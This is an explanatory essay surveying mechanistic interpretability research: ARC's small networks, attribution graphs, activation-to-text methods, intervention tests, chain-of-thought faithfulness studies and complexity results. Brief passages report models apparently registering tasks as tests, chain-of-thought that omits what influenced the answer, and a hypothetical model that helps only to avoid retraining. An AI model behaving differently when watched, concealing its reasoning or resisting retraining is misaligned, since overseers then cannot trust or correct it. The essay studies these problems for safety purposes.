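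It is less clear how far the result extends to other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar periodic features in an image generator that does the same sums with pictures of numbers. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that models without attention can learn a different algorithm for this task. Researchers who have explained one network that does addition can therefore make a good guess about how another does it, but they still need to check that guess.

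### A network with 432 weights

The adding network has more than 200,000 weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of what networks do, has put substantial effort into explaining a network with 432 weights and has not fully succeeded.

That network belongs to ARC's *AlgZoo*, a 2026 collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent longest on the ones that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These models take in the list one number at a time and update a few hidden units at each step. The smallest has two hidden units and ten weights, and handles lists of two numbers. ARC's analysis of it led to a tidier version with weights set by hand:

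```
h1 and h2 start at 0
for each number x in the list:
    new h1 = max(0, -h1 + h2 + x)
    new h2 = max(0,  h1 - h2 - x)
score for first position  = h1 - h2
score for second position = h2 - h1
```

If the list is 3, 5, h1 is 3 and h2 is 0 after the first number. After the second, h1 is 2 and h2 is 0, so the first position gets the highest score, 2. This is correct because 3 is the second-largest number. If the list is 5, 3, h1 ends at 0 and h2 at 2, so the second position gets the highest score. In general, h1 ends up as the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and h2 as the amount by which the first exceeds the second.

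The trained version does almost the same thing, but it gets about 1 list in 13,000 wrong. ARC worked out this error rate from the weights, without running the network on examples. ARC counts a description of a network's parts as an explanation only if researchers can use it to estimate the network's performance in this way.

ARC judges such estimates in two ways. The more practical test compares the estimate with random sampling, which means running the network on many inputs and counting the mistakes. With the same amount of computing, the deduced estimate should come at least as close to the true accuracy as sampling does.

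The stricter test, "surprise accounting", measures how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. A coincidence with a chance of 1 in 2^n counts as n bits. For the ten-weight network, ARC counts 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 bits for some comparisons between them, and 22 bits for two pairs of numbers that each agree to within 1 part in 2^11, a total of 40 bits. ARC claims full understanding only if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to choose the weights. Training plausibly needed about 40 bits of optimisation to produce this network, so the explanation passes.

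ARC also more or less fully understands a network with 32 weights, which handles lists of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The network with 432 weights has 16 hidden units, handles lists of ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of those units do. One holds roughly the largest number before the latest one, and others are built from the largest number with one position left out.

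One way to find the second-largest number in a list is to leave out each number in turn, find the largest of the rest, and take the smallest of those results. In the list 3, 9, 5, leaving out the 3 or the 5 gives 9, but leaving out the 9 gives 5, which is the answer. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 hidden units, while the trained network has only 16. Most of the other eleven units in the trained network are densely connected, and ARC could not match them to parts of its own design or use what it knew to estimate the network's accuracy. It would regard an estimate that matched random sampling as "a major research breakthrough". *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) still presented this as a target for the field.

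This standard is strict. A mechanic can understand an engine very well without being able to calculate its fuel consumption from the blueprints more accurately than a test drive measures it. By the standard we apply to the mechanic, people understand a good deal of the 432-weight network.

ARC still wants more complete explanations because sampling, though it works well for common mistakes, works very badly for rare ones. If a model does something disastrous once in a trillion inputs, a test of a million inputs probably won't find it, but a calculation from the weights might. An explanation that covers five of sixteen units gives little protection, because the rare failure could come from the other eleven.

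### Tracing one answer in a language model

Nobody attempts ARC's standard on a large language model. Researchers instead take one prompt and try to find the main steps between it and the model's answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed the best-known method for this, the attribution graph. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

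The researchers first build a substitute for the model's MLP layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, the substitute uses a large dictionary of features, but it learns to perform the layers' computation instead of reconstructing their activations, so its features can serve as steps in that computation. The researchers then run one prompt and freeze the attention pattern, which determines which words pass information to which others. With the pattern frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is the product of an activation and a weight. They draw the features as points and the effects as arrows, delete the weak ones, and group features with similar meanings by hand.

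One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answers "Austin", and it could have done so in two ways. It might have stored the association between Dallas and Austin directly, or it might first have worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph contains a route of the second kind:

- Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
- Features for "capital" and "state" activate features that push the model towards naming some capital.
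- These two groups together activate features that make the word "Austin" more likely.

There is also a more direct arrow from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both routes.

The researchers then tested the route by intervening on the model. When they suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". With Georgia features, it answered "Atlanta". A mere association between Dallas and Austin would not produce these results.

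Anthropic's researchers reported satisfying insight with this method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples came from those successes. Even then, the graph covered only a small part of what the model did. In a test on a smaller, 18-layer model, the best version of the substitute, running on its own, chose the same next word as the original about half the time. To correct for such mismatches, each graph includes "error" points, which supply the difference between the substitute and the real model on that prompt. These points keep the totals right, but nobody knows what they mean.

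Holding attention fixed leaves another gap. If a model picks option B in a multiple-choice question, a graph may show that the model copied the letter B from the prompt but not why it attended to B, which is what a reader most wants to know.

Each graph also describes how the model processes only one prompt. The Dallas graph does not show that the model follows the same steps for Chicago, let alone that it reasons in steps about medicines. A graph therefore gives something like what Creel calls run transparency, which is knowledge of one particular run, and the number of possible runs is unlimited.

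### Turning activations into words

A person has to interpret an attribution graph, which can take hours even for a short prompt. Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 produce text instead of a graph.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to describe activations in ordinary English. One model receives activations and writes a description, and a second model estimates the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the estimates are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about the activations. The description replaces a sparse autoencoder's list of features, which people would still have to label.

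Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on an auditing task, in which an AI agent had to find out what was wrong with a model deliberately trained to misbehave. They report that agents using the method did better than agents without it, and could succeed even with no access to the training data.

Some of the descriptions concern things that the model does not write in its answers. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports that the descriptions indicated Claude was registering the task as a test in 26% of cases on a standard set of programming problems, and in under 1% of conversations with real users. The commentary also reports some of the method's weaknesses, including that the descriptions can contain false claims and change with the layer that the researcher examines.

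False claims are not surprising, because training rewards descriptions for how accurately the activations can be rebuilt from them, not for being true. A description that says "a French novel from the 1850s" may rebuild the activations nearly as well when the text is a French novel from the 1920s. The difference between 26% and 1% is harder to explain as invention, since the describing model would have to invent more in one setting than in the other. But programming tests also differ from ordinary conversations in subject and style, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

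In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the part of a model's activity that is ready to become words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how changing an activation would affect what the model goes on to write, averaged over many contexts. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) summarises it as a way to find the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize".

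The concepts found in this way account for a small part of the activity, but the model uses them in many ways. Once the concept of France is present in this part, for example, the model can use it to produce the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers blocked this part, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it got much worse at tasks that need several steps of reasoning. They compare this part to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious thought in people.

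This is encouraging for readers who want to know how a model reached a conclusion, because the steps that matter for deliberate reasoning may be among the easiest to read. However, the lens was designed to find only activity with a clear connection to words. Grammar, fluent writing and simple recall depend mostly on the network outside the workspace, which remains about as obscure as before.

### What could 0.01% measure?

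By late 2026, researchers could read parts of large models that nobody could read in 2023. That makes the estimate of less than 0.01% from Hilton, ARC's head of research, look surprisingly low. But the figure as reported has no unit, and its meaning depends heavily on which one Hilton had in mind. According to *Media Monitor*, Hilton also wrote that Cammarata's essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

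The figure is far too low if it counts neurons with usable labels, since Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function. Anthropic put the share of prompts whose main steps researchers can trace at about a quarter, for one older model and on prompts that the researchers chose.

Hilton's estimate of 0.01% looks high if it counts only weights in networks that meet ARC's own standard. In a model with a trillion weights, 0.01% is 100 million weights, while the largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32.

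Another possible unit is performance. Researchers can replace part of a model with their explanation of it and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, showed that the usual version of this measure can be misleading. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, deleting one layer raises the loss to 10, and replacing the layer with a sparse autoencoder's version raises it to 2.4. The autoencoder avoids 7.6 points of the 8-point increase, so researchers can report that it recovers 95% of the loss.

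But the last few tenths of loss take the most computing to remove. By the usual formulas, a model with a loss of 2.4 needs less than 1% of the computing that a model with a loss of 2.0 needs. Measured by the computing needed for training, the autoencoder in the same experiment that gave the 95% figure preserves under 1% of the model. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of 2024 at a single layer typically harmed a model as much as removing 90 to 99% of its training, or more.

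All of these percentages also weight the parts of a network equally. Someone who wants to know whether a model hides its mistakes from its users might need to understand only 0.01% of it, if that is the right part. But if the mechanism for hiding mistakes is spread across the whole network, understanding 0.01% could be useless. Hilton's number is therefore best read as an expert's judgement that nearly all the work remains to be done, which is correct by ARC's standard.

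### Full understanding or useful answers

Researchers disagree about whether full understanding is worth pursuing. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders before it published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* in March 2025. The team tested whether autoencoder features could help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests from users. It compared them with a linear probe, a very simple detector that checks whether a weighted sum of the activations passes a threshold.

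The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of harmful request that were not in its training examples. Detectors built from a few autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. This was disappointing because a detector built from meaningful features should do especially well on unfamiliar cases. Training the autoencoders on chat conversations closed about half of the gap. The team gave autoencoders a lower priority.

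The result is evidence against using autoencoders for this job. It is weaker evidence about whether networks can be understood, because a probe can work without anyone knowing why. A probe also needs labelled examples of what it should detect. People can collect examples of harmful requests, but they cannot train a probe to detect a problem they have not thought of. Autoencoders may still help researchers notice such problems.

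In December 2025 the team went further, announcing a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They now choose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, start with the simplest method that might work, and measure progress by results on concrete tasks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team and was the first author of the paper on the adding network, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". He wants the field to do something like biology on models, and to find out whether there is reason for concern without necessarily tracing every mechanism.

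Leo Gao of OpenAI replied a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao accepts that simpler methods give more value now, but argues that they work less well when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a model that helps people because it was trained to be helpful and one that helps them to avoid being retrained may give identical answers for a long time, but someone who understands the mechanism could tell them apart. He also expects real understanding to carry over to future systems better than tricks that work on one generation of models. He cites increasingly simple circuits, especially in networks trained to have few connections, as evidence of progress.

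Interpretability's original aim supports Gao on one point. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field's founders hoped to identify problems in models before anyone ran into them. Probes and attribution graphs are poorly suited to this because they depend on examples that researchers already have.

Critics doubt that the ambitious goal is attainable. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that researchers want an explanation that is both detailed and short, which may be impossible. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be a billion times smaller than the model.

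The adding network's 200,000 weights reduce to one formula and five frequencies, so very large reductions are sometimes possible. A language model is unlikely to be reduced as much, because much of what it stores is unrelated facts, such as the capital of Texas and the boiling point of ethanol, which no formula connects. But a person could understand the model without keeping all those facts in mind, by learning only the general mechanisms that store and combine facts and looking up individual facts when needed. The objection is strongest if those mechanisms are also numerous and irregular, as most of the units in the 432-weight network seem to be.

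ARC hopes to get around the problem with an algorithm that automatically produces explanations people wouldn't need to read, and uses them to calculate, for example, how often a model would do something harmful. ARC calls this programme ambitious and mechanistic but "perhaps not" interpretability. If it worked, developers could reliably estimate how often a model's rarest failures would occur without knowing what causes them.

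## How can anyone tell whether an explanation of a network is true?

A readable explanation of a network may still be wrong. The cat-and-car reading of unit 4e:55 and Cammarata's V-shape reading both fit the pictures that made the unit famous. To choose between two explanations, a researcher needs a case where their predictions differ. The usual way to create one is to intervene by changing a part inside the network. The researcher then compares the effect on the output with what each explanation predicts.

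### Turning Scar into Simba

In an example from Cammarata's essay, the language model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the film *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. An attribution graph, which traces the main steps behind one answer, identified 18 neurons connected with the film. With these neurons removed, the model answers "Simba", the hero, and gives "Scar" a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91.

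The 18 neurons therefore affect this answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined how much more such a result can prove, using similar experiments on three smaller models. The question "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" takes two steps, from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz first asked only who the main character is, recorded the activations of 12 selected neurons, and copied them into the model while it processed the full question. If these neurons carry the result of the first step, the model should answer "Simba", and all three models did. The copied activations made the model prefer the first step's answer in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and question. Copying activations into 12 random neurons never had this effect.

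Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one. Changing all 12 was enough to change the answer, but the answer rarely depended on all of them. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in one model, and seven and eight in the others. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. This was much more common when the model had been unsure of its answer, perhaps because a small change almost anywhere is then enough.

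Another experiment gives stronger reason for caution, because it shows that a model can depend on neurons that don't store the knowledge it is using. Yavuz asked a fourth, still smaller model ten questions about capitals, each with two options such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. The effect also appeared on ten new questions, so the neurons seemed to hold knowledge about capitals. But when Yavuz set them to their values from other capital questions, the answers hardly changed, because these neurons have nearly the same values on every question.

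Researchers cannot detect this mistake by comparing with random neurons alone. They also have to try the same neurons with values from other inputs. On the two-step questions, values from an unrelated question typically removed 85 to 92% of the preference for the right answer, so much of the effect came from disturbing "Scar" and only part of it from supplying "Simba".

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the same difficulty across the field. Researchers who find a computation that contributes to a behaviour often cannot tell whether it produces the behaviour alone or only together with others.

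### 45,543 readings of one small network

A worse problem would be explanations that describe different algorithms but pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. Their main example uses the two-input task from the first section, where the output should be 1 when exactly one input is on. A programmer could write this in at least two ways. Program A checks that at least one input is on, but not both. Program B checks whether only the first input is on or only the second.

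| x1 | x2 | A: at least one | A: both | B: only first | B: only second | h1, h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no | no | no | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | no | no | yes | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | no | yes | no | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes | no | no | 2, 1 |

The last column rules out program B for the two-input network, because its hidden units have the same values whichever input is on.

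Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network, with two hidden layers of three units each. They first tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit could do the task perfectly. They found 85 that could.

They then listed the ways to read each unit in these circuits as a logical check, such as "at least one" or "both". A unit can have several readings because its activation is a number, while the check gives only yes or no. In the two-input network, h1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It can be read as "at least one" if both 1 and 2 count as "yes", or as "both" if only 2 does. The second reading fails in that network because nothing would then distinguish one input from none, but in a larger network another unit can make that distinction. The 85 circuits averaged about 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in all.

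Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting from two programs for the task and looking for groups of units that could hold the programs' intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied a group's activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked that the output changed as it would in the program. This test is stricter, but they still found 159 perfect matches, including some for each program.

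As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of readings from the first kind of search rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Networks trained on several logical tasks at once had fewer readings, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models learn a great many tasks, so there is some hope that they also have fewer readings. But in a network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

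### Readable features in an untrained network

Researchers can also check a method by running it where there is nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks.

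Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the weights of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, keeping the weights' average size and spread. They trained autoencoders on both the original and the randomized models. A separate language model then described each feature and used the description to judge whether marked words in a text were the ones that activated it.

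In many settings, especially in the larger models, the features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained networks, even though a random network has learned nothing. The readable features probably come from the text itself. A random network still receives the same numbers every time the word "Tuesday" appears, and random weights do not destroy that pattern. When Heap and colleagues gave each word new random numbers at every appearance, the scores fell almost to chance.

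Trained networks did differ in that features in their later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, while features in the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few. A feature for the word "Tuesday" is therefore poor evidence of learning, and a feature for weekly events, however they are worded, would be better. Heap and colleagues want researchers to routinely run their methods on a randomised copy of the network and to measure how abstract the features are. A high score then counts only to the extent that it exceeds the random copy's score.

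For many methods, comparing the trained network with randomised versions takes little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 randomised versions are enough for a standard statistical test, because the chance that the trained network beats all 20 by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. This control is also necessary for interventions, because searches that match algorithms to groups of units have found matches in random networks too.

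### Asking the model

A model that could explain itself would save a lot of work. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether these chains of thought mention what caused the answer.

Twelve models with downloadable weights answered each of 498 multiple-choice questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of misleading hint, such as a wrong answer that the user suggested. This produced 41,832 runs. In 10,276 of them, the hint changed the model's answer. An accurate account of the model's reasoning would have to mention the hint each time, because it helped cause the answer.

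DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged the hint most often, 89.9% of the time, and Seed-1.6-Flash least often, 39.7% of the time. In the 2025 study whose design Young follows, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time. When following the hint meant agreeing with the user's opinion, the average over the 12 models was 53.9%. All these percentages are rough, because three ways of classifying the same texts gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

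Many users see only the final answer, where the models acknowledged the hint much less often. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts, compared with 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that reasoning and answer diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 such cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 19.6% to 94.7%. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. Part of the gap may arise simply because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains.

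Training models to reason does seem to help. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that such models mention the cues that influence them significantly more often than other models. But *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning a model wrote when it gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The two texts were 96% as similar as texts that led to the same answer, so whatever changed the answer left little trace in the reasoning. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

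The hint test works because the researcher planted a cause and knows what to look for. In ordinary use nobody knows the causes in advance, and written reasoning that mentions a hint's influence may be wrong about everything else. Written reasoning is still a good source of hypotheses about what a model is doing, but researchers have to test those hypotheses inside the network.

### Is there an explanation to extract?

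All of these tests assume that a network contains something for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that it does in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A network that does well on new examples must have learned regularities in its training data. Data with regularities can be described more briefly than by listing every case, so the network's internal workings should also have a structure that a shorter description can capture. On their "Explanatory View", the steps a network takes to compute an answer already form an implicit explanation of it, which the researcher's job is to extract.

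An explanation of a network is *behaviourally* faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It meets a stricter standard, *explanatory* faithfulness, if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. For example, if a network adds numbers using rotations, an explanation that it looks up the sums in a stored table would predict its outputs perfectly but be wrong about every step.

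An implicit explanation might still be beyond human understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligent system, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. Its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which nobody has yet defined. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that the principle is true, only that interpretability cannot succeed unless at least the weak form is true. The weak form also needs a unit for measuring "most", just as Hilton's 0.01% did.

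Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts in the 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that networks represent many features as directions. But Smith doubts that a network's whole computation consists of such features, each with a meaning that people can state on its own. If it did, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the network completely, and a safety inspector could just read the catalogue.

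One of Smith's counterexamples is the loop counter in a program that repeats a step ten times. The counter matters to the computation but represents nothing in the input or output, so someone who looked only at the texts that activated it would find no meaning. They would need to understand the program already to know what the counter was for. This objection applies to neuron labels as much as to autoencoder features.

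Another example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Suppose it prefers one move to another because a very long search gave better results on average. The program stores its decision but may not store a reason for it. Smith, borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls such knowledge *tacit*, meaning that it exists only in how the whole system behaves. A model could likewise pursue a goal without containing any feature for that goal, so failing to find a "deception" feature would not show that the model is honest.

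Smith has since become more confident, writing in a LessWrong review of *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* that "is wrong" would have been a better title. Smith also co-wrote the DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

The two positions conflict less than they seem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not assume that features are directions, and a search procedure is a mechanism that people can understand. A programmer can know exactly how AlphaZero searches without being able to give a one-sentence reason for a particular move. Smith's examples are strong evidence against relying on a catalogue. They would count against the Explanatory View only if the tacit machinery turned out to be so irregular that no one could give a description of it shorter than a full copy.

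### Several explanations, or weak tests?

The fourth claim in the first section was that no single correct explanation of a network exists. A network can have many explanations for different reasons, and most of those reasons still leave a fact about the network to discover. The 45,543 readings are therefore weaker support for the claim than they appear to be.

Some explanations differ only in wording. For example, the two-input network can be read as "count the inputs and subtract two when both are on" or as "at least one, minus both". Anyone who knows the quantities in one reading can calculate those in the other, and both readings predict the same output for any change to the hidden units.

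Other explanations are true at the same time. If two lamps are on and each gives enough light to read by, a person who switches off only one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Also testing with both off shows that either is enough. The same may be true of Yavuz's separate groups of neurons, and if so, the single correct explanation is that either group is enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends richer interventions as the main remedy.

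The remaining explanations conflict, meaning they predict different results for some intervention. Researchers can carry out any intervention on a network, so each of these predictions is right or wrong, even if no one has checked it. Most of them go unchecked when researchers only delete everything outside a circuit and look at the final answers, as in the search that produced the 85 circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found conflicts of this kind by varying seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way. The resulting circuits differed and were not functionally interchangeable, so they were not rewordings of the same explanation.

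In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that the field still lacks a clear account of what a circuit is, and without one it is hard to tell when two researchers have found different circuits. Preferring the simplest explanation helps only a little. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their networks.

The tests are mostly too weak, and the fourth claim is wrong as a general statement about networks, though a modest version of it holds. Every explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and what it can safely leave out depends on its purpose. Steering a model and ruling out rare failures may require different explanations of the same network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this, but adds that once researchers have fixed the questions, the permitted kinds of explanation and the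 measure of error, the network determines which explanations do best, though several may tie. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and hold that a network's implicit explanation is unique, but the published paper prints "??" in place of the reference to the argument.

A fact can exist even if no one can find it by trying every intervention. Yavuz could test all subsets of 12 neurons, but 300 neurons have about 10^90 subsets, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

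## Do mathematical theorems rule out understanding a network?

Several theorems seem to forbid understanding a network outright. The theorems are correct, but they rule out much less than that.

### Programs that may never stop

The broadest of these results is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. He proved that if some programs have a certain behavioural property, such as ever printing the word "yes", and others lack it, no procedure can determine for every program whether it has that property.

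The proof builds on the halting problem. Given any program, a programmer can write a second one that runs the first silently and prints "yes" only once the first has stopped. Anyone who could always tell whether a program prints "yes" could then always tell whether a program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

This argument depends on programs that may run forever. An image classifier does a fixed number of multiplications and additions and then stops. If its input is a ten-by-ten grid of black or white pixels, a computer could in principle try all 2^100 inputs. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply, but trying every input at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. A practical method has to use some structure in the network to deal with many inputs at once.

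Chatbots are a slightly different case because they read back the text they have written. With unlimited room for text, a chatbot could in principle carry out any computation, and Rice's theorem would apply to it. But real chatbots can take in only a limited amount of text.

### Computations without shortcuts

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has long studied another obstacle, computational irreducibility. Some processes have shortcuts. For example, a person can work out where a clock's minute hand stands after a million jumps of seven minutes by multiplying and taking a remainder, without following each jump. A process is computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so the only way to learn the outcome is to carry out the steps.

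Wolfram's best-known candidate is Rule 30, a recipe for colouring rows of squares black or white. Each square's colour depends on the square directly above it and that square's left and right neighbours. The new square is black if only the left one of those three is black, or if the left one is white and at least one of the other two is black. The pattern that grows from a single black square looks largely random. Wolfram believes that nobody can find the colour of a square in the millionth row without, in effect, working through the rows before it.

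In his 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning*, Wolfram applies this idea to trained networks. He built very simple systems out of such rules and found that they, too, could learn. He concludes that machine learning relies less on hidden design than on sampling the complexity that simple rules already produce. On this view, training searches through variations for a computation that happens to fit the examples. Its parts need not have separate functions that a person could name, and any explanation of how it works may have to be nearly as long as the computation itself.

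This is a hypothesis about what training tends to produce, and the evidence for it is mixed. The network that adds by rotation is a counterexample, since training produced a mechanism that one formula can describe. Most units in ARC's 432-weight network remain unexplained, so that network looks more like what Wolfram describes.

Irreducibility also limits prediction more than understanding. A person can learn Rule 30 in a minute and know exactly how each row produces the next, but still have no quick way to find out what a much later row looks like. A network with 100 layers has only 100 steps, which a computer can run in a fraction of a second. Questions about all possible inputs are harder, such as whether any input leads to a certain output.

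### The smallest reason for a decision

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) measured how hard it is to answer some of the questions a person might ask about a single decision. One such question is what the decision's minimum sufficient reason is, meaning the smallest set of facts about the input that settles the decision whatever the other facts are.

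Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on four yes-or-no facts and approves anyone with at least 5 points:

```
score = 4*job + 3*savings + 2*house + 1*phone
```

An applicant with a job, savings and a phone but no house scores 8. The job alone does not guarantee approval, because someone with only a job scores 4. The job and savings together guarantee a score of at least 7, so they are a sufficient reason for approval, and no single fact is enough. Such a reason is easy to find for any model of this kind, however many facts it uses. It is enough to rank the facts by how much each helped and take them from the top until together they guarantee approval.

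The ranking no longer works once there are hidden units, because the importance of one fact can depend on the others. Hidden units can also compute any logical formula. The unit max(0, 1 − x) computes "not", and max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), which is h2 in the two-input network, computes "both". A programmer can therefore build a network that approves an applicant only if the inputs solve a given logic puzzle. Answering a question about that network can be as hard as solving the puzzle.

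The standard puzzle is 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false meets every condition in a list, where each condition has three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and problems with this feature form the class NP. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If 3-SAT were in P, every problem in NP would be too. Most computer scientists believe that 3-SAT is not in P, but nobody has proved this.

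Barceló and colleagues found these results for three kinds of model. "Hard" means as hard as 3-SAT, and "harder still" means probably hard even for a computer that could solve 3-SAT instantly.

| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Single unit | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Quick | Quick | Hard |
| Do these facts settle it? | Quick | Quick | Hard |
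| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | Hard | Quick | Harder still |
| How many ways of filling in the other facts lead to approval? | Quick | Harder still | Harder still |

The first two columns count against reading the last one as confirmation that networks are opaque. People usually cite a decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, as a model that anyone can read, yet finding the smallest reason is hard for trees. For a single unit like the bank's formula, exact counting is hard when there are many facts with large weights, although a good approximation is quick to compute. A model can therefore be easy to understand even when some questions about it are hard to answer. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability.

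They also used a finer measure to compare networks of different depths, and found that the smallest change is harder to find in deep networks than in shallow ones. Under a standard assumption, it is harder by this measure to find in networks with 36 layers than in networks with 6.

An applicant rarely needs the smallest sufficient reason, because one with four facts is nearly as useful as one with three. In most cases, the theorems do not prevent a bank from finding a sufficient reason.

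### The smallest circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked similar questions about the inside of a network in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. A sufficient circuit is a set of units that still produces the network's output when everything else is deleted. They proved that finding a small sufficient circuit is hard by turning a known hard problem about groups of friends into a problem about circuits.

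A simplified version of their construction has an input that is always on, a unit for each person, a unit for each friendship, and an output. Each person's unit copies the input. A friendship's unit is on only if both friends' units are on, and the output is on if at least three friendship units are on. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat are all friends with one another, and Cat is also friends with Dan. The network then has ten units: the input, four people, four friendships and the output.

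A sufficient circuit needs the input, the output, three friendships and the people in them. The friendships among Ann, Ben and Cat involve only three people, so eight units are enough. If instead the four people are friends in a ring (Ann with Ben, Ben with Cat, Cat with Dan and Dan with Ann), any three friendships involve all four people, so the smallest circuit has nine units. The network therefore has a circuit of eight units exactly when three of the people are all friends with one another.

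The answer is easy to find for three people, but a programmer can build the same kind of network for many more. Among 1,000 people there are about 3 × 10^41 possible groups of 20, and no known method quickly finds a group of mutual friends in every case. A method that quickly found the smallest circuit in every network would also find these groups quickly.

Researchers can quickly delete units one at a time, undoing any deletion that turns the output off. In the first network, they might begin by deleting the friendship between Ann and Ben. The output stays on because three friendships remain, but these involve all four people, so no other unit can be deleted. The resulting circuit has nine units, although eight would be enough.

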